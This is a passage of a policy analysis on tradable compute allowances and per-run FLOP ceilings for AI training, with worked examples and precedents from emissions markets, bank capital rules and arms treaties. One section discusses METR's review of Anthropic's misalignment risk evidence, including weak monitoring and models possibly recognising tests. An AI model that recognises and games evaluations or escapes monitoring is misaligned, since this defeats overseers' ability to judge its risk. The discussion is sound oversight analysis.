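Even with accurate weights, a weighted market can do worse than one that trades one-for-one. In *Market-based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary Across Sources*, Fowlie and Muller (2013; final journal version 2019) studied a market for nitrogen oxides from power plants in the eastern United States, where plants traded one-for-one although the harm per ton varied from plant to plant. They estimated that trading ratios matched to the damage would have left society worse off, because cutting emissions cost more than expected.

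This can happen with the two factories, where a tonne from A does €30 of harm and a tonne from B does €90. Suppose the regulator sets the best cap for each kind of market based on the costs it expects, but every cut then costs three times as much. The table gives the cost of cuts plus the remaining harm.

| | Costs as expected | Costs three times as high |
|---|---|---|
| One-for-one trading, emissions capped at 140 tonnes | €10,650 | €13,350 |
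| Three-to-one trading, harm capped at €8,400 | €10,200 | €13,800 |
| Charge of €30 per tonne at A and €90 at B | €10,200 | €11,400 |

The three-to-one ratio is better by €450 if the regulator is right about costs and worse by €450 if costs triple. It makes B do more of the cutting even though cuts there are expensive, which is worthwhile at the expected costs but not at triple. Doing nothing would leave €12,000 of harm, so at triple costs both caps are far too tight. The charge does best because it lets the factories cut less when costs rise. Fowlie and Muller likewise found that damage-based charges would have beaten trading at damage-based ratios.

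A cut in compute deprives a developer of whatever it would have gained by using more, which is very hard to forecast. A weighted compute market could therefore go wrong in the same way. But the charge does better in the example partly because each tonne does the same harm however many the factory emits. Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that when harm rises steeply with quantity, a limit on quantity tends to be safer than a charge. So the result is a better argument against fine-tuned weights for different developers than against strict limits on the size of runs. If the harm is a possible catastrophe, a cap that is too tight may also be a smaller mistake than one that is too loose.

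### What banks did with their risk weights

Christoph points to banking as evidence that regulators can work with rough weights. Under the Basel accords, a set of international banking rules, a bank needs capital (roughly, its shareholders' own money) equal to at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets. A €100 million loan requires €8 million of capital if its weight is 100%, and €4 million if its weight is 50%.

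A version of the rules agreed in 2004 let large banks calculate weights from their own estimates of how likely borrowers were to default, and banks in the EU could do so from 2007. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig later found that German banks had systematically understated the risk of their loans, and that banks with more to gain had done so more. In the United States, Matthew Plosser and João Santos compared several banks' estimates for the same loans and found that banks short of capital tended to report lower risk.

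Regulators responded by relying less on the weights. Under reforms agreed in 2017, a bank that uses its own models can't count its risk-weighted assets as less than 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. A separate rule requires the bank to hold capital of at least 3% of its total exposures, which are not weighted by risk.

Standard weights can be wrong too. EU rules let banks give Greek government bonds in euros a weight of zero, so banks needed no capital to cover the risk of default on them. In 2012 Greece's private creditors lost more than half of the bonds' face value.

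A compute market could avoid the worst of this by taking the estimates out of developers' hands, as Christoph suggests. But AI evaluators would lack the track record that bank regulators use to check risk estimates. If a bank expects 1% of 10,000 loans to default and 2% do, its supervisor can see that the bank's model was wrong and correct it. Nobody has a similar record of thousands of frontier training runs and any catastrophes that followed. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage these risks.

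### Judging one developer

METR's work with Anthropic is probably the closest anyone has come to the independent evaluations Christoph has in mind. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed the company's claim that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their makers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material the public had not seen. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing.

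Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

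A regulator would struggle to turn this into a multiplier. Christoph would lower a developer's weight for strong safeguards, but Jurkovic and colleagues found the risk low for a reason that stops applying as models improve. The regulator would also have to set the weight before the next model exists, because a developer needs its allowances before training. It could evaluate only the developer's earlier models and its plans. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

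Giving evaluators more access helps only to a limited extent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's in October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. The published version omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping other developers. In a permit market, those developers would compete for the same allowances and would have no way to check whether Anthropic deserved its risk weight.

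METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which used the same access, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it found that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If crossing such a threshold doubled a developer's weight, a finding of "plausible" would be too uncertain to set the weight. For the riskier developer in the example, the difference between weights of 1 and 2 was worth $4.2 billion.

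Even the developer sometimes has the facts wrong or learns them late. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters were off for these chats over 11 months, and that Anthropic has since downgraded its February verdict. An evaluator who assumed in February that the filters covered everything would have set the weight too low.

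A market would also need comparable weights for all developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a small precedent. It was a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. In June, METR (2026) judged that regular assessments of whole companies looked more promising than assessments of single models, which suits a market that weights developers. But assessing four companies that volunteered is much easier than assigning each a number that determines how much compute it can afford.

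### When a rough weight is better than none

Christoph responds to such doubts that imperfect pricing is still better than none. Mehta makes a similar point about bank risk weights, which are only estimates but have proved useful. They are right in some conditions. In the earlier example, the two developers' harm per unit is 1 and 2. Suppose the regulator adjusts the number of allowances to keep total compute at 12 units.

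| Weight on the riskier developer | Compute, safer and riskier | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no weighting) | 6 and 6 | 18 |
| 1.5 (too low) | 7.2 and 4.8 | 16.8 |
| 2 (correct) | 8 and 4 | 16 |
| 0.5 (wrong way round) | 4 and 8 | 20 |

A weight of 1.5 is well below the true weight but gives more than half of the benefit that the true weight would. A rough weight reduces harm as long as harm is proportional to compute and the regulator knows which developer is riskier. Evaluators can probably identify the riskier developer for some everyday failures, such as agents that cheat, where they can run hundreds of tests.

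Errors in the weights don't cancel out, however, because developers respond to them. Suppose two developers each do four units of harm per unit of compute, and evaluators give one a weight of 2 and the other a weight of 6, so the average weight is correct. With 12 allowances and the same value function as before, the underrated developer buys three units of compute and the overrated one buys one, so total harm is 16. With correct weights, each would buy 1.5 units and total harm would be 12. The developer whose risk is most underestimated gets the most compute. If harm per unit also rises with the size of the run, the error does even more damage.

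Mehta's scheme suggests a partial remedy, since it requires stronger safeguards for models that outsiders have tested less. A regulator could similarly start every developer at a high weight and lower it only as evidence of lower risk came in. Developers would then pay more while little was known about their risk, but this wouldn't help if the evidence was misleading.

Rough weights are least useful when a single run can cause an irreversible disaster. Suppose ten developers each plan one run. Nine of the runs each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and the tenth has a 20% chance, but evaluators rate all ten the same. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 26.9%. If the nine developers halve their risk to get a lower weight, that chance falls only to 23.5%. Stopping the tenth run would lower it to 8.6%, even if the other nine developers changed nothing.

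## Have other regimes combined a tradable total with limits that cannot be traded?

A regulator could stop the tenth run with a limit that buying allowances cannot raise. Governments have combined such limits with a shared total before. US power plants trade pollution allowances under a separate limit for each state. A 1990 treaty let European allies transfer tank quotas to one another, up to a maximum for each country. The naval treaty of 1922 limited both a navy's total tonnage and the size of each ship, but navies could not sell their tonnage.

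### Upwind of North Carolina

American power plants must meet limits on local pollution no matter how many allowances they hold, as plants in the Acid Rain Program did. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets standards for the concentration of six common pollutants in the air, and each state must have a plan for meeting them. A chapter in Cole and Ostrom's *Property in Land and Other Resources* (2012) explains that the government can refuse permits for new facilities in areas where the air fails a standard.

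Those plans mainly protect a state's own air. The Clean Air Act also has a "good neighbor" provision, which forbids plants in one state from contributing significantly to another state's failure to meet a standard. In 2005 EPA tried to enforce it with a market in sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxide allowances that covered 28 states and Washington, DC. Each state had an emissions budget, but its plants could exceed it by buying allowances from other states.

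North Carolina sued and won in July 2008. It argued that nothing in the rule ensured that each upwind state would cut its pollution, not that trading itself was unlawful. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to EPA rules, used Alabama as an example in *State of North Carolina v. EPA* (2008). Power plants in Alabama added to fine-particle pollution in Davidson County, North Carolina. In theory, they could buy enough allowances to cover all their existing emissions. The region would still meet its cap, but the pollution reaching Davidson County from Alabama would not fall.

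EPA replied that, according to its models, the plants affecting North Carolina would cut their emissions even with trading. The judges accepted that this might happen, but a forecast was not enough because the law required EPA to prohibit the pollution. EPA had calculated how much the whole region could cut at reasonable cost, but not how much each state contributed to its neighbours' pollution problems, so it couldn't know whether a given trade would leave a state above its lawful amount.

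The ruling rests more on the wording of the Act than on economics. The Act protects each downwind state separately, so a benefit to Ohio could not make up for harm to North Carolina. An economist, by contrast, might accept a hot spot in Davidson County if trading did more good elsewhere.

### Three allowances for one ton

The court first struck down the whole rule, then decided in December 2008 to leave it in force until EPA wrote a better one. EPA issued the replacement, the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule, in 2011. The Supreme Court upheld its general approach in 2014, and trading under it began in 2015.

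Plants can still buy allowances from other states, but since 2017 each state has had an assurance level, which is its budget plus a margin for ordinary year-to-year variation. If a state's plants together emit more than this level, they must surrender three allowances for each excess ton instead of the usual one, according to EPA's *CSAPR Assurance Provision*.

EPA's *Cross-State Air Pollution Rule (CSAPR) Fact Sheet* (2021) gives an example. A state has a budget of 10,000 tons and a margin of 1,000, so its assurance level is 11,000. Its plants emit 11,200 tons and owe 400 extra allowances for the excess 200. One group of plants receives 500 allowances and has a share of 550 tons with the margin included, but it emits 600. Its 50-ton excess is a tenth of the total for all groups that exceeded their shares, so it owes a tenth of the extra allowances, or 40. In total it surrenders 640 allowances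 for 600 tons. Groups that stay within their shares owe nothing extra.

This group would also have owed nothing extra if the state's other plants had emitted 200 tons less, even though its own emissions would have been the same. The limit applies to the state's total emissions, and plants can trade freely beneath it. This suits a rule that protects people downwind of the whole state, but a plant can't be certain during the year what its last ton will cost, because that depends partly on what other plants emit.

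Checking is fairly easy, because monitors in the chimneys of large plants measure emissions continuously. By 2021, states had exceeded an assurance level only three times (Mississippi in 2019 and 2020, and Missouri in 2020), all in the market for summer nitrogen oxides. So trading continued under the limit, though it is hard to say how much the penalty deterred excess emissions. Many coal plants were closing or running less because gas was cheap, and some states would have stayed within their levels anyway.

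The assurance level is also less strict than its name suggests. EPA explains that having to surrender the extra allowances is not a violation of the Clean Air Act, although failing to surrender them is. A plant that gains enough from emitting can therefore surrender three times the usual number of allowances and keep emitting.

The same penalty can stop AI developers with moderate ambitions but not the one that expects to gain most. Suppose a compute allowance costs $1 billion and each unit above three needs three allowances, so a fourth unit costs $3 billion. The leader in the four-developer example would stop at three units, because a fourth is worth less than $2 billion to it. A developer with twice as much at stake would buy the fourth.

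### A limit for each day

A state can meet its budget for a whole summer and still send a lot of pollution downwind on particular days. Ozone, the main ingredient of smog, builds up over hours and days. The operator of a coal plant with equipment for removing nitrogen oxides may find it cheaper to leave the equipment off and buy allowances.

In March 2023 EPA issued the Good Neighbor Plan for 23 states, and power plants in 22 of them would be covered by a tighter trading programme. EPA (2023) also set a daily emission rate for large coal-fired units, which would have to surrender three allowances for each ton emitted above it. According to the American Public Power Association, the rate was 0.14 pounds of nitrogen oxides per million British thermal units of fuel energy and applied to units of more than 100 megawatts. The penalty would begin only after a unit had emitted 50 tons above the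 rate, since even well-equipped units emit more when they start up or shut down.

A unit that burns 100,000 million British thermal units of coal a day, enough for roughly 400 megawatts, would emit seven tons a day at the permitted rate. If it ran with its pollution controls off and emitted 15 tons, it would exceed that amount by eight tons a day and use up its 50-ton exemption in about a week. After that, it would have to surrender 31 allowances for each such day instead of 15. Lower emissions at other plants could not reduce that number, though they could reduce the penalty for exceeding a state's assurance level.

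There is almost no evidence of how well this would have worked. The daily rate was due to start in 2024 for units that already had the equipment. By then, lower courts had blocked EPA from imposing the plan on 12 of the 23 states, and in June 2024 the Supreme Court put it on hold for the states and companies that had asked. According to *Air Transport Rules*, from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, the Court did so because EPA had justified the cuts by what they would cost across all the states in the plan and hadn't adequately explained whether the same cuts would still make sense if some states dropped out.

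EPA then suspended the plan in the 11 remaining states (EPA, *Federal Good Neighbor Plan*, 2024). In January 2026 the Trump administration proposed to approve eight states' own plans. EPA's *Proposed Approval of State Plans to Address Cross-State Transport* (2026) describes this as the first phase of reconsidering a "deeply flawed" policy. The federal plan was still on hold that spring, and Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program lists it as slated for rollback. Plants must meanwhile keep to the earlier Cross-State programmes for an older and weaker ozone standard (EPA, *Interstate Transport for the 2015 Ozone NAAQS*), so the limits on states remain in force but the limit on individual units does not.

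A compute treaty could raise the Supreme Court's question too. If a regulator sets each country's limit assuming that 20 countries take part, it needs to decide in advance what happens to the limits when five leave.

### Tank quotas

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe is a closer match for compute because its members feared one another. Sixteen members of NATO and six of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed it in Paris in November 1990. It covered five kinds of weapon between the Atlantic and the Urals, and its stated aims included removing the ability to launch a surprise attack.

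Article IV gave both alliances the same total for each type of weapon, and Article VI capped any single country at roughly a third of the two alliances' combined total. Article V added limits for the flanks, the northern and southern edges of the area. The last column shows how much the Soviet Union received when the Warsaw Pact divided its total in Budapest that month.

| Weapon | Each alliance | Any one country | Each alliance's active units on the flanks | Soviet quota |
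|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 4,700 | 13,150 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 5,900 | 20,000 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,700 | 6,000 | 13,175 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | No limit | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | No limit | 1,500 |

Article VII let countries change their quotas. A country that wanted a larger tank quota had to notify every other member at least 90 days ahead. If the increase would take its alliance over the total, one or more allies had to reduce their quotas by the same amount, beforehand or at the same time. The treaty had no rules about payment, and no country could acquire quota from the other alliance.

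Hungary, for example, had a quota of 835 tanks. If it had given up 200, Poland could have taken them all, but the Soviet Union could have taken only 150 before reaching the limit for a single country. The Soviet Union could not have acquired any quota for armoured vehicles, aircraft or helicopters, because it started at the maximum. The largest holder could therefore acquire little extra quota from the start, while smaller countries could still trade.

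A country that received a transfer also had to obey limits on where it put its tanks. Around Germany the treaty had nested zones, each with its own limit, and a larger zone's limit included the weapons in the zones inside it. Armies could usually move weapons away from the centre, but not into an inner zone that was already full. The flank limits prevented the Soviet Union from withdrawing its tanks from Germany and massing them opposite Norway or Turkey.

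Members inspected one another much more thoroughly than most earlier arms treaties had allowed. Each country reported its weapons and their locations every year. Teams of up to nine inspectors could arrive with 36 hours' notice and wait until they were in the country to name the site they wanted to see. The host could not refuse them access to a declared site, and after the first few years it had to accept inspections at up to 15% of its declared units and sites each year. By the November 1995 deadline for reductions, members had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons.

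Inspectors could count tanks well, but it was easier to exploit the limits on what the treaty covered. Before signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the treaty set no limits. It also reassigned three army divisions to coastal defence under the navy and claimed that their equipment didn't count. The other members objected, and in June 1991 the Soviet government agreed to count the equipment and to destroy or convert some of the weapons it had moved east. A country with a compute quota might similarly send chips abroad or claim that a training cluster was used for weather forecasting.

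### The dispute over the flanks

The Soviet Union broke up before the treaty came into force. Its successors divided the Soviet quotas in Tashkent in May 1992, with Russia getting 6,400 tanks and Ukraine 4,080. The Czech Republic and Slovakia split Czechoslovakia's quotas two to one when they separated in 1993. These are probably the best-known redistributions under the treaty, and neither was much like a sale.

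Russia's share of the flank limits allowed it 1,300 tanks and 1,380 armoured vehicles in the military districts around Leningrad and the North Caucasus, some of which had to be kept in storage. In 1993, President Boris Yeltsin asked the other members to drop the limits, arguing that they had been designed for a different country. War began the next year in Chechnya, which lies in the North Caucasus. Russia was over the limits when they took effect in November 1995.

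Norway and Turkey, which the limits were meant to protect, did not want to give them up. In May 1996 the members negotiated a compromise with Russia, which was already breaking the limits. They shrank the flank zone, and from 1999 Russia could keep 1,800 tanks and 3,700 armoured vehicles in the area that the old zone had covered. The negotiation nearly tripled Russia's limit for armoured vehicles there, even though that limit could not be traded.

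The compromise also confirmed that Russia could seek some of its neighbours' quotas through free negotiations. Georgia, Azerbaijan, Moldova and Ukraine feared that Russia would pressure them into giving up quota or accepting Russian troops. When the US Senate approved the change in 1997, it formally stated that any of them could refuse.

The single-country limit of 13,300 tanks would not have stopped Russia from taking over every quota that the other successor states had received, because its total would have been only 13,150. The drafters had set the limit with the Soviet Union in mind, so it allowed Russia, a smaller country, to double its quota. Limits on how much compute one holder can have could fail in the same way if a regulator based them on the largest developer of the day and the industry then changed.

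The trading groups became outdated too. Poland joined NATO in 1999, but under the treaty it was still in the eastern group. It could in principle take quota from Russia, now a potential enemy, but not from Germany, its ally. A revised treaty, signed in Istanbul in November 1999, would have replaced the groups with national limits and territorial limits that also counted foreign forces. Countries could still have transferred quota, but the revision would have restricted how far a country could raise its limits this way in any five-year period.

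The revised treaty never came into force. NATO members refused to ratify it while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova, and Russia stopped applying the original treaty in December 2007. The inspections and lists continued among the other members. Russia withdrew on 7 November 2023, and the NATO countries in the treaty responded by suspending it, though it still formally exists.

The right to trade lasted as long as the limits did, and trading had little to do with the treaty's failure. Russia left over NATO's expansion and the deadlock about the revised treaty, amid much worse relations with the West. But the flank dispute shows a weakness of rigid limits. Russia could only obey, renegotiate or cheat, whereas a power plant operator in Mississippi could exceed the state's level by paying more.

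### Battleships of 35,000 tons

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 is the closest precedent for limiting both total compute and the size of each training run. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed on a total tonnage for capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. Article V limited each ship to 35,000 tons, and Article VI limited its guns to 16 inches.

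| Country | Total for capital ships (tons) | Ships of the maximum size | Total for aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 9 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 |

The totals were not tradable. A navy could divide its tonnage among ships as it liked, within the size limit, but the treaty had no provision for transferring tonnage to another country. Article XVIII even banned giving or selling a warship to a foreign navy.

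Trade would have undone the treaty's main bargain, which fixed the ratios between rival fleets. Japan's naval staff had wanted 70% of the American total, and Japan accepted 60%. If the United States had sold Japan the right to one ship of the maximum size, the combined total would have stayed the same, but the American total would have fallen to 490,000 tons and Japan's would have risen to 350,000, or 71% of the American total.

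The limit on individual ships addressed a different danger, that one navy would build a much larger and better-armed ship and force its rivals to follow at great expense. Britain had made other fleets look obsolete in this way with HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906. In 1921 it ordered four battlecruisers of about 48,000 tons each, but cancelled them under the treaty and built two battleships, *Nelson* and *Rodney*, within the limit. To save weight, the designers put each ship's nine 16-inch guns in front of the bridge, so that a shorter stretch of thick armour could protect them.

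Because tonnage was scarce, designers got more out of each ton. In 1941 the US Navy commissioned USS *North Carolina*, a battleship with roughly the same size as *Nelson* and the same number of 16-inch guns, nine. Its top speed was about 28 knots, five more than *Nelson*, largely because it had better engines. The size limit had slowed the growth of battleships but had not fixed how powerful they were. Similarly, a limit in FLOP would allow better models as training methods improved.

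The limit also depended on what counted as a ton. The treaty measured a ship fully manned and armed but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. It allowed each navy two aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The US Navy built *Lexington* and *Saratoga* at about 36,000 tons, relying on a clause that let navies add 3,000 tons of protection to existing ships.

Others lied about the size of their ships. No country had a right to inspect another's ships. Each had to tell the others when it began and completed a new capital ship, along with the ship's dimensions and tonnage, and the others could compare this with what their attachés and spies reported. Italy announced its battleship *Littorio* as a 35,000-ton ship when it was laid down in 1934, but the completed ship displaced more than 40,000 tons. Italy's *Zara*-class cruisers were over 11,000 tons, although the limit was 10,000. In 1936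 an accident brought one of them, *Gorizia*, into dry dock at Gibraltar, where British engineers could see that it was too heavy. The British government apparently let the matter drop.

American designers, meanwhile, were so anxious to stay within the cruiser limit that their first attempt, USS *Pensacola*, was about 900 tons under it. Because there were no inspections, the limit put the navy that took more care to comply at a disadvantage.

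Cruisers also show why a size limit may need a total as well. The 1922 treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could build. The maximum quickly became the standard, and the large navies competed in how many they had, so they had to agree on totals in London in 1930. The totals for heavy cruisers were 180,000 tons for the United States, 146,800 for the British Empire and 108,400 for Japan. That treaty also allowed a small trade within each navy, which could shift tonnage between its light cruisers and destroyers by up to 10% of the total for the category receiving it.

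Even then, Japan built ships that could be converted from one category to another. Its *Mogami*-class ships counted as light cruisers because they carried 6.1-inch guns, but their turrets could be replaced. After the treaties lapsed, the navy fitted them with 8-inch guns, which gave it four more heavy cruisers.

Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and the Washington treaty expired at the end of 1936. Less than a year later Japan laid down *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18.1-inch guns. Its designers had started work in 1934, when the treaty still banned building a battleship over 35,000 tons but did not ban designing one.

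## Would a fixed ceiling on each run make compute trading safe?

A compute market could combine tradable allowances with the Washington treaty's two limits, one on the total and one on each ship. Developers would trade allowances under a cap on total compute, and each training run would be limited to a fixed number of FLOP. Unlike American power plants, which can buy allowances to emit more, developers could not exceed the per-run limit however many allowances they held.

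### Ten units and a ceiling of two

Suppose again that the cap is ten units of compute and that the harm from a run is the square of its size. Ten runs of one unit each do 10 units of harm in total. If one developer buys every allowance and uses them all in one run, the harm is 100 units. With a ceiling of two units per run, the worst possible outcome is five runs of two units each, which do 20 units of harm in total.

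Harm can't exceed 20 however the developers trade. A run of *c* units does *c* × *c* harm, which is at most 2 × *c* if *c* is no more than 2. Adding up all the runs gives at most twice the total compute. More generally, if a run does *cᵃ* harm and *a* is at least 1, a cap of *Q* units and a ceiling of *K* units limit total harm to

*H* ≤ *Q* × *Kᵃ⁻¹*

| Exponent *a* | Ten equal runs | Worst case with a ceiling of two | Worst case without a ceiling |
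|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| 4 | 10 | 80 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 5,120 | 10 billion |

The ceiling helps most when the exponent is high, which is also when risk weights are hardest to get right. The regulator can enforce the ceiling without knowing the exponent. But a ceiling alone isn't enough, because without a cap on total compute, developers could do a hundred runs of two units each and cause 400 units of harm.

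If harm grows more slowly than a run's compute, the ceiling increases total harm. With an exponent of 0.5, one run of ten units does 3.2 units of harm, but a ceiling of two forces developers to split the same compute into at least five runs, which do at least 7.1 units. The ceiling also does nothing about who buys the compute. With an exponent of 2, if a careless developer does three times the usual harm and buys all ten units, its five runs do 60 units of harm instead of 20.

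Compute trading would have to be enforced differently from a carbon market, where companies surrender allowances after the year ends, because by then a developer could have trained an illegal model and copied it. A regulator could require developers to register each run in advance and assign allowances to it by number, so that the market's records would show when a run was approaching the ceiling. Those records would still depend on the rules for what counts as one run.

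### Ceilings in published proposals

Several people have drafted ceilings, though none of the proposals below sets up a market in allowances.

The "cap" in Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a per-run ceiling. The draft treaty would ban AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, and states would have to regulate those above 10²¹ FLOP. It wouldn't limit how many systems anyone could build below the 10²⁴ threshold. States would review the limits at least once a year, and a new international agency could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. A companion plan, *Taking control* (2023), makes an exception only for research inside a secure multinational consortium.

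Miotti's ban covers possessing and using a system as well as developing it, so it would have applied to GPT-4, which OpenAI had already trained with an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and released. The draft also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, although developers do most AI training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Without a conversion rule, a developer could argue that most of its compute didn't count.

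The MIRI agreement, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, has the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP but applies it only to new training. People could keep using DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but nobody could train another model on that scale. The draft articles set a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models. They allow supervised exceptions for fields that the agreement's technical body considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

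The MIRI agreement would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so a single small cluster is a poor way to break the ban. But the same chips could reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which a run needs approval, in 18 days.

Aguirre's limits in *Keep the Future Human* are much higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a model. Developers in the United States would have to register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Clusters that can exceed 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (about 2,500 H100s) would need regular permission from a remote controller to keep computing. An international agency could lower the limits as algorithms improved, or raise them if it judged that safe, for example after developers proved their systems were safe.

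Other drafts set two compute limits and allow only an international laboratory to train models between them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes Tolga Bilge's plan, which sets the lower limit at 10²³ FLOP and the upper limit, which nobody could exceed, at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The last column of the table shows how many ceiling-sized runs the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could have completed in a year, if they had all sustained the speed assumed earlier and done nothing else.

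| Proposal | Extra duties begin at (FLOP) | Ceiling (FLOP) | Possible runs at the ceiling per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10²¹ | 10²⁴ | 200,000 |
| MIRI agreement | 10²² | 10²⁴ | 200,000 |
| Bilge | 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 8,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 200 |

The ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand, partly because the plans have different aims. Training Grok 4 took about half the compute Aguirre's limit allows, so that limit would stop developers from using much more but would not affect existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much training compute would produce a particularly dangerous model, and they think a limit that is too high would be far worse than one that is too low.

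### How better methods erode the ceiling

If methods keep becoming six times as efficient each year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a fixed FLOP ceiling will allow six times as much effective compute after one year and 36 times as much after two. After about three and a half years, a 10²⁴ FLOP run could produce a model as capable as one trained with Grok 4's compute today.

Lowering the ceiling to match efficiency gains wouldn't be enough. In the ten-unit example, suppose harm is proportional to the square of effective compute and methods become six times as efficient. The table shows the worst case a year later.

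| Regulator's response | Largest run, in units | Its effective compute | Runs at the ceiling | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 12 | 5 | 720 |
| Cut the ceiling to a sixth | 0.33 | 2 | 30 | 120 |
| Cut the ceiling and the cap to a sixth | 0.33 | 2 | 5 | 20 |

If the regulator cuts only the ceiling, each run is as dangerous as before, but the same total compute is now enough for six times as many runs. Cutting the cap on total compute as well restores the original limit of 20 units of harm. But if that cap includes inference, cutting it also takes compute away from ordinary users, so the regulator might prefer a separate cap for training.

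Miotti's yearly reviews would be too slow at this rate, because the effective compute of a run at the ceiling would grow sixfold between reviews. A regulator could instead publish a schedule in advance, much as the EU does for its carbon cap, and lower the ceiling by about 14% a month. But the schedule could be based on the wrong rate. If methods became ten times as efficient each year, the effective compute of a run at the ceiling would still more than quadruple in three years. The recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining, which Cotra and Denain analysed, is a reason to doubt that anyone can forecast the rate well.

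The MIRI agreement deals with this problem more directly, by banning research that advances AI towards superintelligence, including some research on algorithms. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their ceiling to become more capable before the agreement takes effect, perhaps much more. Once it does, inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers to find forbidden work. The ban would probably be harder to enforce than the ceiling, because an idea is easier to hide than a data centre. Even without a ban, a ceiling might slow research, since some techniques can only be shown to work in large runs.

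### One holder, many experiments

Under a ceiling of two units per run, one developer could still buy all ten units and use two for its main run and eight for experiments. If the experiments made its methods three times as efficient, the main run would be as capable as a six-unit run was before. That run would do 36 units of harm, more than the supposed maximum of 20.

Developers already seem to spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. A ceiling would widen this gap, because developers that could no longer improve their models by training them on more compute would have more reason to look for better methods.

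A regulator could address this with a holder limit. If no developer could use more than four of the ten units, a developer that completed a run at the ceiling would have only two left for experiments, and using the whole cap would take at least three developers. Defining the limit as a share of the cap, such as 40%, would be sensible because a fixed number becomes looser as the cap falls. Similarly, the tank treaty's single-country limit became too generous when the Soviet Union broke up.

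A holder limit makes the market less efficient if the leading developer would make the best use of additional compute. It also doesn't stop developers from advancing by sharing discoveries. If four developers each have 2.5 units and publish everything they learn, their methods might improve as fast as those of one developer with ten units. The limit mainly prevents one developer from getting far ahead of the others.

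### Compute spent after training

Developers can also make a model more useful without a larger training run. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 20% of the time and a computer can check the answers. Ten independent attempts give it an 89% chance of solving the problem at least once. This takes ten times as much inference as a single attempt but no extra training. Formal proofs and some kinds of software are easy to check this way, but many other tasks aren't.

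In early 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that most planned AI laws assumed that better models came from more pretraining, while companies were turning to reasoning during inference. Caputo also cited growing evidence that pretraining might be reaching its limits. OpenAI's 2026 results have made that part of the argument outdated, but the gap in the laws remains. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that regulators often leave out compute used to generate artificial data or to train the models that score another model's answers. Even a complete count would be imperfect, because some uses of compute improve a model much more than others.

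Of these ceilings, only Aguirre's limit on running speed covers inference directly. The limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second is the output of 250,000 H100s at the speed assumed earlier, enough to run about a million copies of a half-trillion-parameter model, each writing 100 tokens a second. Aguirre's definition seems to add up the compute of agents that use one another's work, but not of separate conversations with different customers.

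This limit is too high to stop the largest joint efforts so far. If the 10,000 agents that solved the fluid-flow problem had run on a model of that size and speed, they would have used about 1% of the limit. Under a lower limit, inspectors would have to tell whether thousands of copies were working together or serving separate customers, which is hard to judge from a chip's activity alone.

### A ceiling on ability

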